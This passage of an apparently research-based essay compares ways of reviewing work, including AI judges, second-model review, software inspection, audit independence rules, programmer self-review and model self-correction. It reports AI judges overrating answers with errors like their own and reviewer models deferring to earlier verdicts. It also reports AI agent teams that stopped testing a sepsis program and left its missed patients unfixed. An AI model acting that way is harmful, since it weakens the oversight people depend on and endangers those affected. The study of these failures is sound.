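Random picking is a weak baseline, because one wrong option is often much more tempting than the others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share errors, since they would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. The 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong. It differs from the correlation in the formula because it doesn't account for how often both are wrong.

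A model reviewing an answer may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A user who switches to another model to avoid self-preference may therefore keep some of the same bias.

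Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

Combining the reviewers' lists and checking each finding makes more sense than taking a vote, which would discard a correct finding that only one reviewer made. If one reviewer in 15 points out that the summary contradicts page six, anyone can check page six. However, the combined list will also include every reviewer's false alarms.

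### Choosing a second model

Song's follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help*, combined lists in this way. Of the 150 errors planted in Claude's files, a fresh session of Claude found 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses is 0.31.

Together the two models found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for the best pair of Claude reviews. But on the 29 files where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only to 58.0%.

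Skill and independence can partly substitute for each other. If the first reviewer misses 40 of 100 flaws, a second who also misses 40%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 28 undetected. A weaker second reviewer who misses 60%, but independently, leaves 24. One who misses 80% leaves 32, even if independent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model in Song's study, roughly resembled this last reviewer. Its findings overlapped least with Claude's, but it found only 20% to 24% of the errors.

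The best choice of reviewer may also depend on the kind of work. On technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 42.1% and the fresh Claude session 24.5%. On code, Claude was slightly ahead, with 40.7% against 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors in the code (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more false alarms. These differences are hints at most, because there were only ten files of each kind and Song didn't test the differences. Using an outside model hardly helped with omissions, of which GPT-5.4 found 21% and Claude 19%.

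Outside reviewers also have gaps in their knowledge. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms came from something the reviewer didn't know. Most of these wrongly claimed that one of the maker's tools or features didn't exist. The outside models labelled 55% of their false alarms major or critical, compared with 28% for Claude. Some of these false alarms may have been real flaws that nobody had planted, but a user can't safely save time by checking only the findings marked as serious.

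A reviewer who sees an earlier verdict may defer to it. Song mentions a pilot in which models worked in a chain, and the later ones, which could read the earlier ones' conclusions, only confirmed them. The pilot has no published figures, so it is weak evidence, but letting the second reviewer finish before seeing the first one's verdict takes no extra work.

### Software inspection

Programmers have had a formal procedure for review by others since the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the one used at IBM. The team usually consists of a moderator, the designer, the programmer who writes the code and a tester. The designer and programmer take part, but the moderator runs the meeting and should preferably come from an unrelated project.

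Everyone first studies the material alone, along with a checklist of common errors and their signs. When the team inspects a design, the programmer who has to build it usually explains it aloud in their own words, and the others ask questions. This seems a good way to expose missing explanations, because the speaker has to work from what the designer wrote. The team records each error but doesn't discuss how to fix it. Afterwards the moderator checks the corrections, and if they affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

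Fagan reports that in an insurance company's program of 4,439 statements, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and later tests found another 8, so inspections caught 82% of the errors found. Nobody found any more in the first six months of use. Fagan also reports a case from systems programming in which inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

Both rates leave out errors that nobody found. If the insurance program had contained ten more of these per thousand lines, the inspections would have caught 68% of the errors, not 82%. This is one reason not to compare the 82% with the 37% and 40% of planted code errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 found. Song knew about every planted error, so those percentages take into account the ones that no reviewer caught.

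The rates are also weak evidence for the value of outsiders, because a full inspection of systems code took 90 to 100 person-hours, and one programmer with a checklist and that much time might also find many errors. Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are looser meetings run by the work's author. Inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing. Reviewers may have been less deferential when the author wasn't running the meeting, but inspections also had trained moderators and checklists, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

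It isn't clear that the meeting matters. Fagan reports that teams found far more errors in the meeting than while preparing for it. But Tian (2007), in lecture slides for *Software Quality Engineering*, summarises later experience as showing that reviewers find most defects while preparing and use the meeting to consolidate their lists. If Tian is right, two people who read the code separately and compare notes could get most of the benefit. Many software teams now do something closer to this, with one or two colleagues reading a change on screen before it goes into the product. Fagan's percentages don't apply to these reviews, which are much quicker and often have no checklist.

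Fagan also insists that managers never use the error counts to appraise programmers. The rule addresses the maker's stake in the result, which remains even when someone else does the review. A programmer who expects to be punished for errors has a reason to argue with every finding.

### The self-review threat in auditing

Accountants go further than programmers and sometimes forbid the maker's firm from doing the review. *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, sets out the international rules for firms that audit a client and also sell it other services. Doing both can create a self-review threat. For example, a firm might value a bus company's depots and later audit the accounts that include the valuation.

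Before accepting such work, a firm has to ask whether the results might affect the client's accounting records, its financial controls or the accounts that the firm will audit, and whether the audit team might evaluate or rely on judgments the firm made while doing the work. If the answer to both is yes, the threat exists.

For public interest entities, such as listed companies, the code forbids the service outright, however small the sums, on the grounds that no safeguard can reduce the threat enough. IRBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024), from South Africa's audit regulator, lists bookkeeping and the preparation of financial statements among the forbidden services. Auditors may still give advice on matters that come up during the audit, such as how to correct an entry, as long as they don't take over management's decisions.

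For other clients, the firm may use safeguards. It can have people outside the audit team perform the service, ask someone who wasn't involved in it to review the work, or get an authority such as the tax office to clear the result in advance. If none of these is enough, the firm must narrow the service, give it up or resign from the audit. The first two safeguards remove much of the production context but leave the firm's financial stake unchanged.

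These rules show that accountants take the risk of self-review seriously, but they are not evidence that separation makes audits more accurate. IESBA justifies the stricter rule for public interest entities by the public's "heightened expectations" of independence, which is a reason to care how an audit looks as well as what it finds. The effect on accuracy would be hard to measure, because a misstatement that the auditors miss is counted only if someone discovers it later. Separation could also have a drawback, since a firm that has kept the client's books knows them better than a newcomer does.

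### When checking is everyone's job

A second reviewer can make the first one careless. If the writer of the 100-flaw report knows that a colleague will check the tables, they may not check them themselves. If each independently misses 40% of the flaws, 16 remain after both have checked, but 40 remain if only the colleague does. The colleague would have to cut their miss rate from 40% to 16% to make up for the skipped self-review.

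Psychologists call the general problem diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies showing that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set, and that alone would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

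Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a manager split the work into eight parts for eight programmers. In each comparison, all the agents ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one and five points for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so neither its ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would do on another.

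Because the goals conflicted, a low score might reflect a decision to save money instead of a flaw that everyone overlooked. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they had noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The behaviours would therefore explain 84% of the gap. However, the model that coded them from the transcripts had each program's final score, which may have biased its coding. On the news task, the behaviours clearly accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

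Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried having a dedicated reviewer, another programmer or the manager approve each programmer's part. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system was no more reliable. A group chat helped in some cases.

Two other changes worked better. In the first, the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. This raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, mostly because teams went back to testing and fixing, though the effect varied between models. In the second, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This added 15 points, apparently by making each agent more cautious, though teams didn't test more. Together the two changes added 32 points and were the most reliable combination on both tasks.

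The experiment used only Claude models. It compared teams with single agents, so it doesn't show directly that makers check their work less because they expect a review. But the safety lead was one of the eight programmers and had written part of the system it was checking, so it wasn't an outside reviewer.

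## When makers can check their own work

Makers such as the safety lead know things about the work that the finished page doesn't show, which gives them one advantage over outside reviewers.

Suppose the ticket machines on Route 4 failed for most of May, and the writer of the bus report filled the gap with last year's figure. The number looks like the others in the table, so a colleague could check every sum and never suspect it. Only the writer knows it's a guess. The writer also knows that the town council asked for figures by route, and remembers writing the paragraph on fares in ten minutes before a meeting.

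The epistemic argument is about flaws that looked right to the maker, so it doesn't cover flaws like the borrowed figure, which never did. Outsiders can also raise false alarms because they know less than the maker. Some of those in Song's follow-up came from reviewers who didn't know that one of the maker's tools existed.

But a maker who knows about a shortcut may not report it. The writer probably decided in May that last year's figure was close enough, and someone who judges their own reasons leniently will decide the same in December. The methods that seem to work for finding out what makers know replace their general verdict with narrower questions.

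### Engineers reviewing their own programs

The Personal Software Process (PSP), devised by the engineer Watts Humphrey, teaches programmers to improve their work by measuring it. On the course, programmers write a series of small programs and log when they introduced and removed each defect. In later exercises they review their design before writing the code, then review the code before compiling and testing it. Compiling translates the code into a form the machine can run and exposes many syntax errors. Because the programmers made these defects themselves, the data are more relevant to self-review than experiments with planted errors.

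Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, analysed the last three programs of 92 engineers. On average, design reviews caught 53% of the defects the engineers had introduced in the design, and code reviews caught 62% of those introduced in the code. Like Fagan's figures for inspections, these percentages leave out defects that nobody found. If the final tests caught only half of the defects that reached them, as Vallespir and Nichols assume, the true figures are about 43% and 51%.

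The reading speed made a difference. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, examined two sets of PSP data, with 371 and 246 programs. Engineers who kept to the recommended rate of 200 lines of code an hour or slower found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. The rate still mattered after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for the engineers' ability. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, gives separate averages for faster and slower reviews in two programming languages:

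| Review | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Design, C | 48% | 67% |
| Design, C++ | 50% | 60% |
| Code, C | 42% | 53% |
| Code, C++ | 44% | 55% |

The difference for C++ designs was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Paulk also found no reading rate at which reviews suddenly got better. A model that combined reading rate with ability, program size and working time explained only 2% to 10% of the variation between reviews. Many engineers found all of their defects or none, which is easy to do in a small program with only one or two.

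Engineers chose their own speed, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful. The way the PSP measures time may also exaggerate the effect of speed, because finding more defects makes a review look slower. Vallespir and Nichols explain that the clock for a phase keeps running whatever the engineer is doing, and that fixing a code defect during a review took about two minutes. An engineer who reads 200 lines in 50 minutes and then spends ten minutes fixing five defects therefore has a logged rate of 200 lines an hour, not 240.

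The claim that these reviews take no extra time depends on which time is counted. Finding and fixing a code defect took 1.9 minutes in review and 14.4 in testing, while a design defect took 5.3 minutes in review and 23 in testing. But the defects that reached testing may have been harder ones, and these figures leave out the time engineers spent reading sound code. When all the time in each phase is included, code review took 28 minutes per defect, less than the 39 for testing, but design review took 42.

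Methods and Tools' *Personal Quality Management* concludes that engineers can review their own code if they do it correctly, and that the PSP disproves the popular belief that they can't. The data do refute that belief taken literally, since people caught around half of their own real defects. But they don't show that makers do as well as other people, because no outside reviewer read the same programs. Paulk's dissertation includes some data from a pilot project where five programmers reviewed their own work before the team inspected it. In most of its tables the team found far more of the design defects, but two of the tables seem to have their columns reversed, and the project had only 15 modules.

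### What a checklist changes

In the PSP code review that Vallespir and Nichols describe, an engineer takes one item from a checklist and goes through the whole program looking only for that kind of defect. If they notice something else, they mark it and move on. When they reach the end, they take the next item and start again from the top. Each engineer's list comes from the log of their own past defects, and they update it to cover the few kinds that cause them the most trouble.

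The bus writer could have a list like this too. One item might be "For each sentence about a quarter, find the figure in the table that supports it." The writer would then turn to page six and check each sentence against the table instead of the belief that produced it. Another might be "Which figures are estimates?" For Route 4, the writer can answer that without relying on the colleague, who doesn't have the information. The question also leaves little room for leniency, because a writer can easily decide that last year's figure is good enough but can't easily deny that it's an estimate.

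Going through the text once for each item also keeps the reader's attention at the right level. Someone looking only for unsupported figures is less likely to start correcting punctuation.

However, a list of past defects contains only the defects that somebody found. A writer who has always confused the revenue column with the ridership column won't list that mistake if nobody has pointed it out. In the PSP, the compiler and the tests expose defects that the engineer's own review missed, but a writer would need a colleague's corrections for that.

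The data can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the habit of reviewing at all, because all the engineers were supposed to use a checklist in these exercises. Vallespir and Nichols also advise a break of between an hour and a day before reviewing. Engineers who start too soon may see what they expect to see, and those who wait too long may forget what they meant. The advice is sensible, but they give no measurements to support it.

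### Ranking one's own papers

Machine learning conferences have tried using authors' rankings of their own papers, which may be informative even though authors overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) proposed the isotonic mechanism, in which authors with several submissions rank them from best to worst and the conference uses the ranking to adjust the reviewers' scores.

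Write y₁ to yₙ for the reviewers' scores, listed in the author's order from best to worst. The adjusted scores r₁ to rₙ are the ones that minimise

(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)², subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ

The conference changes the scores as little as possible to make them agree with the author's ranking. Suppose papers A, B, C and D score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks them A, C, B, D. In that order the scores are 8, 4, 7 and 3, so B has a higher score than C although the author thinks C is better. The smallest change that fixes this is to give B and C their average, 5.5, which makes the scores 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If D had scored 6, it would be above that average, so B, C and D would all get the average of their three scores, 5.67.

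The adjustment never changes the total of an author's scores, so authors can't raise all their scores by praising everything. If an author ranks all their papers as equal, the scores don't change. Authors only compare their own papers with each other, so their high opinion of their work as a whole doesn't affect the scores.

Authors might still lie about the order. Su proves that an honest ranking gives the highest expected benefit under three assumptions:

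- The author knows the true order of the papers. (A weaker version also holds, in which an author who is unsure does better with a more accurate ranking than with a less accurate one.)
- The reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, so that swapping two papers wouldn't change the odds of a harsh or generous score.
- The author's benefit is the sum of the benefits from each paper, and an extra point is worth at least as much on a high-scoring paper as on a low-scoring one.

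Lying hurts the author because of the last assumption. A false ranking tends to conflict with the scores, and the adjustment then pulls those scores together. Suppose a paper's benefit to the author is the square of its score. If the true order is A, B, C, D, an honest ranking leaves the scores at 8, 7, 4 and 3, for a total benefit of 64 + 49 + 16 + 9 = 138. Swapping B and C changes both of their scores to 5.5, which reduces the total to 64 + 30.25 + 30.25 + 9 = 133.5.

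Su defends the assumption by arguing that very high scores bring talks and awards, which matter much more to a career than a poster. But some authors only want as many acceptances as possible. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example of an author with three papers that score 2, −1 and −1 at a conference that accepts any paper scoring zero or higher. Ranking the papers honestly gets one accepted, while ranking the best paper last changes all three scores to zero and gets all three accepted. Su points out that authors could also submit extra weak papers to raise the scores of their other papers, or rank a co-author's good paper last to help their own.

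### Tests at a machine learning conference

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tried the mechanism at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field. They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions, and promised not to use them in any decision. To test whether the adjusted scores were better, they picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other reviews. The average squared error fell by 19% to 23%, from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

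Some of the reduction in error may not have come from the authors' knowledge. If two papers are equally good, any ranking will contradict the reviewers' scores about half the time. When it does, averaging the two scores tends to bring both closer to the truth. Even an arbitrary ranking could therefore reduce the error when reviews are noisy and an author's papers are similar.

There is more direct evidence that authors knew which of their papers were better. The conference accepted 38% of the papers that authors had ranked highest and 26% of those they had ranked lowest. Authors had ranked three of the six papers that won the top award, and they had put all three first. However, this would happen by chance about one time in eight if each of those authors had submitted two papers. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that over the next 16 months the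 highest-ranked papers received about twice as many citations as the lowest-ranked. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' first choice. The rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

The advantage was modest for any one author. In 42% of cases, the paper an author ranked lowest scored at least as high as the one they ranked highest. The authors had put the chance of this at 37% on average, so they were only slightly too confident. Reviewers may also have been wrong in many of these cases. When NeurIPS had two sets of reviewers assess the same papers in 2021, the second set would have rejected about half of the papers the first set accepted.

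Only 59% of authors surveyed in 2023 thought they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. ICML was cautious when it first put rankings to real use in 2026. Ranking was optional, and the conference didn't use the adjusted scores to accept or reject papers. It told the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, which papers had a large gap between the original and adjusted scores, but not whether the ranking had raised or lowered the score. The chairs could then look at the reviews again or recruit another reviewer.

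In May 2026, Su, Zhang and colleagues were running a randomised experiment at the conference and expected to report the results later that year (*Rejoinder*, 2026). They acknowledge that authors may learn to exploit the system over several years, for instance by favouring the papers of students about to look for jobs. The mechanism also can't help an author with only one paper. It identifies papers for a conference to look at again, but someone else still has to find the flaws in them.

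### When a second look helps a language model

Early studies found that language models often made their answers worse when reviewing them without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether this depends on the task. They gave five models six sets of tests and had each model review and revise its own answers, with no tools and no hint about which answers were wrong.

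The gains were largest and most consistent on satisfiability problems, where the model has to make a list of conditions true all at once. For example, the conditions might be "x or y", "not x, or z" and "not y, or not z". Making x and z true and y false works. Finding such an assignment can be very hard when there are many conditions, but checking one is easy, because the model only has to go down the list. These are the results on 234 problems:

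| Model | First answer right | Right after review | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

(The last column is a share of all the problems.) This result is more useful to someone who wants a review than the effect of adding "Wait" to a wrong answer, because here the models also had right answers and almost never changed them to wrong ones.

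When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers to the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it corrected 12.75% of them but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate 23 types of task in the collection by how easy their answers are to check. Reviews tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). On movie recommendations, which had one of the lowest ratings, accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

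The pattern has exceptions. The largest gain in the collection, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles that the raters considered harder to check than most other tasks. These puzzles require a lot of reasoning, and a second attempt may help with that even if the answer is hard to verify. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at least slightly. A clue has no list of conditions to satisfy, and Haiku seems to have treated the request for a review as a request for a different clue.

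The instructions probably explain part of the success on satisfiability. The review prompt told the models to check every condition one by one, while the original prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all. The review also gave the models more computation, and Stav and colleagues didn't test whether using the same amount on a longer first attempt would have worked as well. They also didn't compare the reviews with those of a fresh session, so the study shows that models can successfully review some of their own work, but it doesn't rule out that the production context made the reviews worse.

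### Checks that don't depend on judgment

A short program could check a satisfiability answer more reliably than any of these models. When a check like this is available, it matters much less who made the work. If the bus report gives a total of 850,000 trips but its four quarters add up to 841,000, at least one figure is wrong, and even a writer who is confident in the draft can find the discrepancy by adding the quarters.

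Running a program is an external check of the same kind. In the PSP data, the engineers' own reviews and the compiler missed about a quarter of the known design defects and a fifth of the known code defects, which were found only when a test failed. Evaluators that operate the finished program, like Anthropic's, get some of the same benefit because they can check whether, for example, a record button actually records.

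Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Lean would reject any attempted proof of the false lemma about 2ⁿ − 2, so the failed proof would alert a model that had treated the lemma as true.

But an external check only tests what somebody has specified. Adding up the quarters won't reveal that the May figure for Route 4 is a guess. A programmer who believed that Saturday was a working day, as in one of Song's planted errors, would write a test that expected the same, and the faulty function would pass. Lean would accept a proof that assumed the false lemma, and a reader would have to notice the assumption in the statement of the theorem. It would also accept sound proofs of the wrong theorem, such as formal versions of Aletheia's 50 answers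 to misread Erdős problems.

A proof checker is especially useful when there are more proofs than people have time to read. Suppose a company posts 720 mathematical manuscripts by a language model and withdraws three the next day over a sign error. Mathematicians can't read hundreds of papers in a day, so the share withdrawn, 0.4%, isn't an error rate.

A person or a model can easily miss a plus sign that should be a minus, and the error can ruin a proof. The proof checker Lean would reject any step that depended on it. Suppose 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, come with proof code that a computer can check. Readers who want to know whether the formal theorem is true can run that code instead of following the argument. They still have to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper, but that usually means reading only a few lines. Someone has to read the proofs in the other 400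 or so.
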